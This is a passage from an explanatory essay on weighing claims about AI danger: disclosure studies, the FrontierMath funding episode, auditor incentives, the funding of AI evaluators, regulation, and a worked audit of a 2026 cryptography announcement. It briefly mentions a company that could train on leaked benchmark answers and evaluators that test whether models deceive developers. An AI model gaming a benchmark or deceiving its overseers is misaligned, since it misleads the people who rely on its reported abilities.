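| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

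Disclosure made advisers exaggerate more, and estimators didn't fully allow for the increase. The advisers' figures rose by $4.00, while the gap between those figures and the estimators' guesses widened by only about $2.50. Cain and his colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that some felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned.

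The coin experiment was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice could bring them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was within two cents of the true average, even though individual guesses were further off. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for an average of about $190,400. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,394. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

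Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice they distrust. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, some advisers gained by steering people towards the worse of two prize draws. Of the people given this advice, 52% followed it when the conflict was hidden and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Those told by the adviser trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable implying that the adviser was corrupt. People were far less likely to follow the advice when an outside source told them about the conflict privately.

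Readers of a report on AI danger don't have to face its authors, so this pressure should be weaker. They can often check the methods too, whereas the estimators received only a number. Some experiments have found that disclosure helps, but in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Loewenstein and colleagues found that disclosure worked when people received clearly biased advice and unbiased advice together, each correctly labelled. Readers of AI research rarely have such a pair.

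### Late disclosure at FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, revealed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for it.

OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath benchmark was a bigger problem than its funding. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all of them and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was still setting aside. A company with the answers could train a model on them. The arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI did so, but people who read about o3's score in December did not know to ask whether it had.

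Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as FrontierMath's funder. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and got permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The contract had always allowed Epoch AI to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring them, but many were never told. A contractor complained about this in the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director apologised.

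A useful disclosure would therefore have to cover not only who paid but also who owns the test, who has seen the answers and who can delay publication. Epoch AI promised to improve, and its *Our funding* page now lists its funders in detail. The page shows about $48 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022, nearly half of it in October 2026. It also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and investments in AI and semiconductor shares. Epoch AI thus depends mainly on a donor that worries about AI, but it also gains when the AI industry prospers.

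### A disclosure that names each recommendation

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, has a much more specific disclosure. Three of the report's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and auditing to AI companies and governments. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Gekker and colleagues list the recommendations that could bring these firms business. They also disclose that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop on which the rankings are based.

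This makes it possible to compare the authors' interests with their conclusions. Five of the report's ten most important priorities are also in the disclosure:

- partnerships between government and industry;
- auditing protocols for AI companies;
- permission rules for AI agents;
- mathematical proofs of security properties;
- risk management for AI agents.

A sceptical reader can use the overlap to decide which chapters to check first, but it doesn't prove bias. Outside experts took part in the ranking, and a security firm would naturally work on problems that experts consider important. The disclosure is also incomplete, because the conflict-of-interest statement does not discuss another author's job at Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that could benefit from higher spending on AI security.

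Gekker and colleagues sent the disclosure to the report's peer reviewers, citing research showing that this sharpens scrutiny. The first field experiment on the question found no such effect. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly decided which reviewers at a medical journal would see the authors' disclosures. Reviewers who saw them rated papers 2.74 out of 5 on average, and those who did not gave 2.70. Even for papers with declared conflicts, the ratings were 2.96 with disclosure and 2.85 without, so disclosure did not make reviewers much harsher. The reviewers still believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it.

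RAND also asked its reviewers to check whether anything in the method could favour the authors' firms and whether the evidence supported each recommendation. Instructions like these may work better than a declaration alone, but John and colleagues did not test them.

### Registration and the fall in positive heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence for pre-registration. It covers 55 large heart trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

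Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, they could have presented almost half of these trials as successes, which is not far below the earlier rate.

But registration was not the only thing that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that it caused the fall:

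- The institute became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones.
- Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add.
- Researchers reported their methods more fully. For example, the share of papers with a diagram accounting for every patient rose from 17% to 56%.
- Many earlier trials measured things like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery. Most later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder to change.

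In Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 18 of the 25 later trials were funded before the US registry opened in 2000, so researchers must have planned them before they could register them there. Only one of those 18 found a benefit. Registering late could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the last moment, but the other changes probably explain part of the fall in positive results.

The details of the registered plan also matter. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur and Cook examined 15,992 test results from randomized trials in leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Registered studies showed about as much of it as unregistered ones, but studies that had also registered a complete analysis plan showed significantly less.

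Registration is voluntary in AI research. Active Site registered its trial of novices in the laboratory, but no general law requires AI companies to register a safety test before running it. Some companies publish frameworks that state which abilities would trigger stricter safeguards. These thresholds work like a registered plan only if the company also fixes the test, the number of attempts and the passing score in advance. A public register would also show how many tests a company ran and never published.

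### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors competed for the work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants in the new system and left the rest in the old one. In the new system:

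- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

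Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. Many of these false readings fell just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than better auditors.

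Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, an auditor who received a higher fee but faced no re-checks could still take a bribe. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but it does not come from random assignment.

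Gujarat's auditors were biased towards reassurance because the factories wanted to pass. AI evaluators are often accused of the opposite bias, towards exaggerating danger. A flat fee and random re-checks should help with both biases, since neither measure rewards a particular answer.

### Who chooses AI evaluators

No major evaluator of AI models works under a system like the new one in Gujarat.

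| Evaluator | Who pays | Who decides what it may test |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old system | The factory | The factory hires the auditor |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | A central pool | The regulator requires access, and a lottery picks the auditor |
| METR | Mainly donors | AI companies, by agreement |
| Apollo Research | Donors and customers | AI companies, by agreement |
| US and British government institutes | Taxpayers | Companies, for unreleased models |

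METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but they give it extensive free use of their models. According to its home page, it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A company that disliked the results could refuse to take part again. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged that the organisation is "not immune from conflicting incentives". She described a rule that let employees of AI companies donate within limits, whereas METR's website rules out gifts from employees of frontier companies. Anyone judging a particular METR report should check which rule applied at the time.

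In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR also stated that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Journalists and companies that call its work an audit are therefore claiming more for it than METR does.

Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive their users or developers. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It cited fast-growing demand for its research and tests, and set up a team to build products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents. A frightening result about agents could now help to sell those tools. But companies that buy evaluations may prefer a lenient evaluator, as the factories did. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* commits Apollo Research to preventing a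 "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside the companies, with the same access as employees. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In November 2026 it announced a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators spend four months following training, testing and internal use, and publish reports. Better access should make it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem. But Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The pilot's reports will be more convincing if OpenAI cannot edit them or end the arrangement over an unwelcome finding.

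### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring independent tests. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company picks the evaluator. The company also sends its full report to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

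California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It does not require an outside audit. The law also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This covers exaggerating a danger as well as concealing one, so California could in principle penalise a company for threat inflation. Proving it would be difficult because most disputed warnings are predictions or matters of emphasis.

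Researchers proposed the STREAM standard in 2025 for how companies report tests for chemical and biological dangers. It is also voluntary. A company that follows it explains which threat a test represents, gives a sample question, and describes how it scored the answers and how hard it tried to get the model to succeed. It also compares the model with people where possible and states what result would have changed its conclusion. These details would help readers spot many of the tricks sponsors use, such as an unfairly weak comparison group, but would not show whether a company had left out a whole test.

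Several groups proposed stronger audits in 2026. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded an institute called AVERI to promote them. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he compares AI models to vacuum cleaners, whose batteries go through independent safety tests. AVERI will research standards but not conduct audits, so it will not earn fees from the rules it recommends. Brundage suggests that accounting and testing firms could do the work. Many accounting firms already depend on clients who choose and pay them, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose errors that overstated the company's profits by hundreds of millions of dollars.

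Gekker and colleagues also recommend auditing protocols. Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators work without a licence. Licensing could keep out incompetent evaluators, but it could also protect the few firms that already have a licence from competition. None of these proposals will remove the main conflict of interest if companies can still shop around for an evaluator.

### Scarce evaluators and secret details

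Assigning auditors by lottery works only if enough qualified auditors take part. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the researchers could use. Few organisations can test a frontier AI model for biological or cyber danger, and Barnes writes that METR struggles to recruit partly because AI companies pay so much. If companies regularly report that they found nobody suitable, the exception in the European code could therefore become the norm.

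Random re-checks need fewer people. Suppose a government institute repeated one in five of an evaluator's tests, chosen at random. If the evaluator misreported five results, the institute would have about a 67% chance of repeating at least one of them. With ten misreported results, the chance would be about 89%. That risk could be enough to discourage misreporting, provided the institute had access to the same version of the model and published any disagreement.

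Tests that contain hazardous details are harder for the public to check. Companies can't safely publish their best test questions about making a pathogen, and SB 53 lets them redact information to protect public safety, security and trade secrets. This secrecy could also hide a badly designed test. A sensible compromise is to let a second evaluator with security clearance see the full test, then publish the scores, the comparison group and that evaluator's verdict. Readers would still have to trust the second evaluator, but would no longer depend on the company alone.

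The hardest objection is that many donors to evaluators such as METR presumably give because they worry about AI. A central funding pool would weaken the link between one result and the next payment. But if years of reassuring results convinced the public that AI was safe, governments or donors might close the pool, so evaluators would still have a collective interest in the public remaining somewhat alarmed.

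Gujarat's regulators could limit this kind of bias because a second team could measure the same chimney. Researchers can likewise repeat an AI test to check a model's score. But repeating the test can't settle whether the task was a fair stand-in for a real attack, or whether a score of 60% justifies an alarming headline. To help with those judgements, a funder could pay a sceptic and a worried researcher to agree on the test and the meaning of each possible result before either sees the scores. Neither would have to be impartial, since each would have a reason to object to a test that favoured the other.

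## A step-by-step audit of a danger claim

Most danger claims reach the news before an independent evaluator has examined them, so readers have to do some of the checking themselves. The nine steps below also work on reassuring claims.

1. Split the announcement into claims about capability (what the AI did), uniqueness (whether other systems could do it), consequences in the real world, and what people should do about it. Strong evidence for one of these can make the others look better supported than they are.
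2. List what every party stands to gain, critics included. The list helps in deciding which claims to check first, and a critic's motives matter as much as a company's.
3. Compare the headline with the methods and data. In drug research, reviewers with conflicts of interest reported much the same numbers as everyone else but drew more favourable conclusions from them.
4. Separate "could" from "will", which readers of the missile forecasts failed to do.
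5. Find checks by parties with different interests, and ask where they got their information. Several confirmations that rest on one source add little to it.
6. Look for costs that the source has borne and for statements against its interest, because a bluffer is less likely to make either.
7. Ask whether the source also publishes null results. Otherwise nobody can tell how many dull results lie behind the alarming ones.
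8. Discount the claim by a stated likelihood ratio. Other people can argue with a number more easily than with a general feeling of distrust.
9. Write down a dated prediction and score it later. People tend to remember their good forecasts and forget the rest.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. Their capability claim was that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", and did not claim to be unique. Their claim about consequences was that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

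They also demanded that everyone move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers. Their second demand was that governments not slow legitimate research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as a response to people who want to restrict American AI companies' work on cryptography.

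In the week before the joint statement, many people confused two discoveries. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum methods, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately. Those discoveries are the weaknesses described in the joint statement, and they affect cryptography already in use.

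Almost everyone who commented had something to gain:

| Party | Gain if people take the danger seriously | Gain if people are reassured |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | A reputation for very powerful models | Less pressure to restrict their research |
| NSA | Faster protection of American secrets | Easier spying on foreigners who keep the old methods |
| Britain's cyber agency | Support for the security spending it wants | Public calm |
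| Security companies | More customers | Little |
| Owners of Bitcoin | Little | A higher price |
| Outside cryptographers | Credit for those who raised the alarm early | Credit for those who doubted it |

Some of these gains had already appeared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that shares in security companies soared that week and Bitcoin plunged. Anthropic's shares had set a record on 3 December. *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had recently called for urgent investment and warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The companies' net interest is the hardest to work out, because they benefit both when people are impressed by the discovery and when people are calm about it. The joint statement would encourage both reactions.

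### How much a "broken" code matters

The companies withheld their methods, data and "exact discovery timelines", so outsiders cannot check the headlines against the evidence or check that the companies made the discoveries separately. As Johnson points out, neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected standards or said whether the flaws only weaken them or defeat them completely.

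Most outside speculation concerns P-256, an elliptic curve that many websites use to prove their identity. Its security relies on a hard problem about points on the curve. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier reports hearing from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken. He explains that cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness to read real messages.

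The best attack on P-256 known before this week takes about 2^128 steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 11 trillion years to complete it. If the AI models found an attack that takes 2^100 steps, it would be 268 million times faster and cryptographers would certainly call P-256 broken, but the machine would still need 40,000 years. At 2^80 steps, it would need two weeks. The public evidence does not show which of these figures is closest to the truth.

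Other people made stronger claims than the companies did. Martin found false posts on social media saying that RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, had been broken. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the security company Cloudflare, had received a private briefing and posted about it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his post, which told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needed replacing. This is sensible advice because a large quantum computer would defeat RSA too, but readers could easily take it as a list of what AI had already broken. Two people familiar with the research told the Financial Times that it had not broken RSA-2048, the version common in online finance.

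The NSA's own recommendations support them to some extent. Its advisory accepts RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, and with 2,048-bit keys for some old systems. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher, infers in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that AI has probably made no progress on factoring.

### From a weakness to actual harm

Ruling out an "immediate" threat does not rule out a later one. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, also noticed that the US agencies had ruled out only an "immediate and widespread" threat. His *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) suggests that the attack may already be practical for the few organisations that can afford it. Compatibly with this, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that he did not expect criminals to exploit the discovery and that it would remain "the domain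 of national security", which may reassure bank customers but would not reassure diplomats.

The harm could also come long after the attack, because spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a better method. Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, but he does not much care who reads his Amazon purchase history in 75 years. The same mathematical weakness can therefore be an emergency for an intelligence agency and hardly matter to a shopper, so the NSA's urgency and the companies' calm could both be justified.

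### Who has confirmed it

The strongest named confirmation outside the United States came from Whitehouse on 3 December. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not name the affected algorithms, and Martin's article mentions no British test of the attack. The NCSC's statement adds some support because a government with its own codebreakers has publicly vouched for the claim, but it is not a separate reproduction. The agency also kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, which suggests that it does not expect disaster next year.

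Much of the apparent agreement among outside cryptographers that P-256 is the problem comes from a single sentence in an NSA advisory. The NSA told organisations to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists, and gave "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521" as an example. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves, including P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Schneier quoted his analysis, and Bellovin called it the best he had seen. Counting these as three separate confirmations would repeat the mistake of RAND's strategists, who did not realise how much of their information came from the Air Force.

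The sentence may also mean less than Valsorda thinks. The security developer Matthew Garrett points out in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each broad type, so leaving one off the list does not in itself mean that it is insecure. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi made a similar objection, summarised in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). The NSA dropped P-256 from its list about a decade ago, so its absence now is weak evidence of a new attack. Kobeissi is not a habitual doubter, since he had called a result he saw before Anthropic's 30 November papers "very significant".

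Schneier's anonymous source adds some evidence, because it did not depend on the wording of the advisory. Schneier's own judgement that the matter "seems real and important" also deserves some weight. He had rejected Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year and reportedly advises one of its competitors, so he had no obvious reason to favour the company.

### What people gave up

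Google has taken the most disruptive public step. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity, if they use P-256 keys. Visitors to a site that still relies on such a key will see a full-page warning. This will annoy users and force websites to replace their certificates in about three months. Google's interests are mixed. It competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and so gains when Anthropic's models look impressive. Google joined the two companies and five others in supporting the government's advice. It did not give a newly discovered weakness in P-256 as its reason, so it could be following the NSA's list without separate evidence.

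Anthropic and OpenAI promised to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The move takes engineering time, and outsiders can partly check it by looking at the encryption on the companies' public websites. The companies also gave up, at least for now, the fame of publishing a major mathematical discovery. int08h quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's research chief told staff to stop using its AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography, and feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". If the report is right, OpenAI gave up more by restricting its own research, and did so shortly before the joint statement defended such research against outside restrictions. It may have thought a short pause was sensible but a law wasn't. Schneier expects a pause to help for only a few months, until models that anyone can download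 catch up.

The companies' reassurance is an imperfect example of a statement against interest. Critics accuse them of profiting from fear, but a panic could also have led the government to restrict their models. Caputo and colleagues describe the companies and the Trump administration coordinating their statements to calm people down.

The evidence on null results is better, at least for Anthropic. Of the four papers it published on 30 November, one described the theoretical attack, and the other three supported the security of lattice-based encryption, the type that the new standards use. Valsorda found even the attack reassuring, because AI companies had evidently searched the new standards for weaknesses and this was the best they had found. But the companies have not said which older cryptographic methods their models attacked without success. A full list would help attackers choose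 a target, but a count of the attempts and failures would reveal much less.

### Does the advice follow?

Even if the weakness is real, that alone doesn't mean everyone should rush to post-quantum cryptography. Schneier was surprised by the advice to do so, because the new algorithms have been studied much less than the old ones and might be more vulnerable to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI answer that the new standards rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. That is reassuring about this attack, but it doesn't rule out future attacks on the new standards.

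A hybrid system is a more convincing answer. It combines an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to defeat both to read a message. Valsorda notes that the NSA previously recommended against hybrids and now allows a widely available one. Organisations can follow the advice without relying entirely on the newer mathematics. The demand for a faster switch is well supported, partly because quantum computers were already a reason to switch. The companies' demand for freedom to continue their research needs a separate argument, because a real weakness could be a reason for either more research or tighter control of it.

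### Putting a number on the claim

Suppose someone began that week believing there was a 20% chance that AI had found a real weakness in cryptography now in use. "Weakness" here means only that the cryptography is easier to break than experts had believed. The ratios below are judgements, not measurements, and each one takes into account the reports listed above it.

| Evidence | Trusting reader | Sceptical reader |
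|---|---|---|
| Statement by Anthropic and OpenAI | 3 | 1.5 |
| NSA warning | 10 | 3 |
| NCSC confirmation | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Google's plan to drop P-256 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Belief after all four | 96% | 62% |

The NSA gets the highest ratio because it has expert codebreakers and would be badly embarrassed by a false alarm. The NCSC gets a low one because it heard the news from its American partner. Even the sceptical reader concludes that a real weakness is more likely than not.

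The same reports are much weaker evidence about practical danger. One claim about that danger is that a rich government could already use the attack to read some messages. The companies might deny an "immediate threat to the public" 95% of the time if this claim were false and still do so 80% of the time if it were true, because they had other reasons to calm people down. A reader who gave the claim a 10% chance before the denial should lower it only to 8.6%. A reader who applied one discount to the whole announcement would either doubt the weakness too much or trust the reassurance too much.

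### What would settle the rest

The companies could prove a lot without revealing their methods. If the weakness is in elliptic curves, outsiders could create a random secret key on a smaller, 160-bit curve and publish the matching public key. Recovering the secret key by previously known methods would take about 2^80 steps. If Anthropic or OpenAI returned it within a day, using a modest number of computers, anyone could confirm the answer in moments. The challenge would not work if the attack relied on a feature specific to P-256. The challenge would also confirm which type of cryptography is affected, although most cryptographers already suspect which one it is.

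To judge the danger, outsiders would also need to know what an attacker needs. int08h lists some possibilities. An attack that needs many signatures from one device would threaten particular targets. If an attack needs one gigantic table, a government might pay for the table once and then attack many keys cheaply. An attack that needs only the public key, and also works on other curves, would be the most serious.

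In the meantime, a reader can write down forecasts such as these. The probabilities are examples.

| Prediction | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The US government or either company names an affected algorithm | 30 June 2027 | 80% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI both report that they have finished switching | 31 July 2027 | 65% |
| Outside researchers publish a working attack on a reduced version of an affected algorithm | 31 December 2027 | 60% |
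| A government or security company confirms a real theft that used the weakness | 31 December 2027 | 5% |

The Brier score is a simple way to grade forecasts. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Saying 50% always scores 0.25. One forecast proves little about anybody's judgement, but after thirty or forty, a person who regularly overstates danger will have a visible record of predicted dangers that never occurred.

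The choice of prediction also matters. Chrome will probably drop P-256 on schedule whether the new attack is devastating or merely interesting, so that event would not help anyone judge how serious the attack is. An absence of known thefts would also be weak evidence that the attack is minor, since organisations are replacing the affected cryptography and spies rarely disclose what they have stolen.

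### The same steps on a reassuring claim

Two days before the joint statement, a cryptocurrency news site published bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The article's opening summary concluded that there was "no immediate threat", because no public evidence showed that the findings could reveal the private keys of Bitcoin wallets.

One claim here is about RSA and the other is about Bitcoin. The site serves cryptocurrency investors and would probably lose readers if they stopped investing. But it also reported the bad news that Bitcoin's price had fallen sharply and that investors were worried about their wallets.

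The RSA claim has reasonable support from the Financial Times' two sources and the NSA's willingness to accept RSA as a stopgap. But it does not help Bitcoin owners, because Bitcoin wallets do not use RSA. They use signatures based on a 256-bit elliptic curve called secp256k1, and Valsorda suspects that 256-bit curves are weak. Nobody has publicly confirmed whether this curve is affected.

The lack of public evidence is also weak support. The companies were withholding their methods, so the public would have seen no evidence whether or not the attack worked on Bitcoin. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and it should not change anyone's mind. Official statements that there is no immediate threat are better support, although Whitehouse's reassurance was about bank accounts.

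As for costs, Tsai quotes a CoinDesk report that 50 bitcoins moved from each of four wallets, untouched since Bitcoin's first year, to newer, more secure addresses within hours of the US warning. The owners were presumably taking precautions, but they may have known no more than anyone else. A suitable prediction would be that, before the end of 2027, nobody will demonstrate a theft from a Bitcoin wallet by calculating its private key. bloomingbit's conclusion may well turn out to be true, even though its argument was poor.

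### An audit of the whole field

These steps can expose a weak claim, but they can't show whether company money systematically produces alarm. To find that out, researchers would have to collect many evaluation reports and compare their conclusions by funder, as Barnes and Bero did for reviews of passive smoking.

They would first define "alarming", for example as a conclusion that a model gives serious help with a harmful task beyond what ordinary resources provide. An assistant would remove the names of funders, authors, companies and models from each report. Two coders would then classify every report separately, without knowing who had funded it, and a third would settle disagreements. Writing style or test design could still reveal a company, so the coders should also guess each report's funder. If they guess correctly far more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

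In an invented example, the coders find that 36 of 60 company-funded reports have alarming conclusions, compared with 24 of 60 other reports. The rates are 60% and 40%, which gives a ratio of 1.5 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 2.18. A newspaper could report that AI companies' studies are 50% more likely to have alarming conclusions.

The gap could appear without any bias, because companies get to test their strongest models first. The table divides the same 120 reports by the model's age.

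| Models tested | Company-funded, alarming | Others, alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | 32 of 40 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Older | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

For models of the same age, both groups raise the alarm equally often. The companies have a higher total only because two-thirds of their reports cover the newest models, compared with one-third of the outside groups' reports. Totals can also hide a real company bias towards alarm, for example if outside groups mainly tested models that already worried them. Researchers should therefore compare reports on the same model and the same danger wherever they can.

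They could also have the coders rate each report's results separately from its conclusions. A stronger model should produce more alarming results and more alarming conclusions, so its strength cannot easily explain a conclusion that goes beyond the report's own data. If company-funded reports drew such conclusions more often than others, that would be better evidence of bias than the ratio of 1.5.

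The interval of 1.03 to 2.18 is also too narrow if the reports come from a handful of organisations. Suppose each group of 60 came from five organisations with twelve reports each, and reports from the same organisation were slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.1. The interval would then run from about 0.87 to 2.57, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Even if every report were independent, researchers would need about 97 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 60% and 40%. The coders can read only published reports, so the audit would miss a company that hides its dull results or its frightening ones.

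### Ways to misuse the procedure

The easiest way to misuse an audit is to demand proof only from opponents. A person can do this while carrying out all nine steps and still feel rigorous. Someone who distrusts AI companies might reject the joint statement because its methods are secret, then accept the word of two anonymous people that RSA-2048 is safe. Someone who fears AI might believe Schneier's anonymous source about P-256 but dismiss the Financial Times' sources about RSA.

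Small differences in trust compound. Suppose a person starts at 50% and reads three alarming reports and three reassuring ones, all equally good, so each should get a ratio of 3 in its own direction. They should finish at 50%. If they give the reassuring reports full weight but the alarming ones a ratio of only 1.2, they will finish at 6%, and with the opposite bias they will finish at 94%. One safeguard is to imagine, before settling on a ratio, that the same source had used the same evidence to reach the opposite conclusion. Another is to let someone who disagrees choose the next claim to audit.

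A person can also keep splitting a claim and asking for more evidence until no announcement could pass, as the tobacco executives did. To prevent this, an auditor should say at the start what evidence would be enough and what to do if it does not arrive in time. An organisation that must keep secrets for decades has good reason to replace P-256 whether it puts the chance of a real weakness at 62% or 96%, and would be foolish to wait for the companies to publish their methods.
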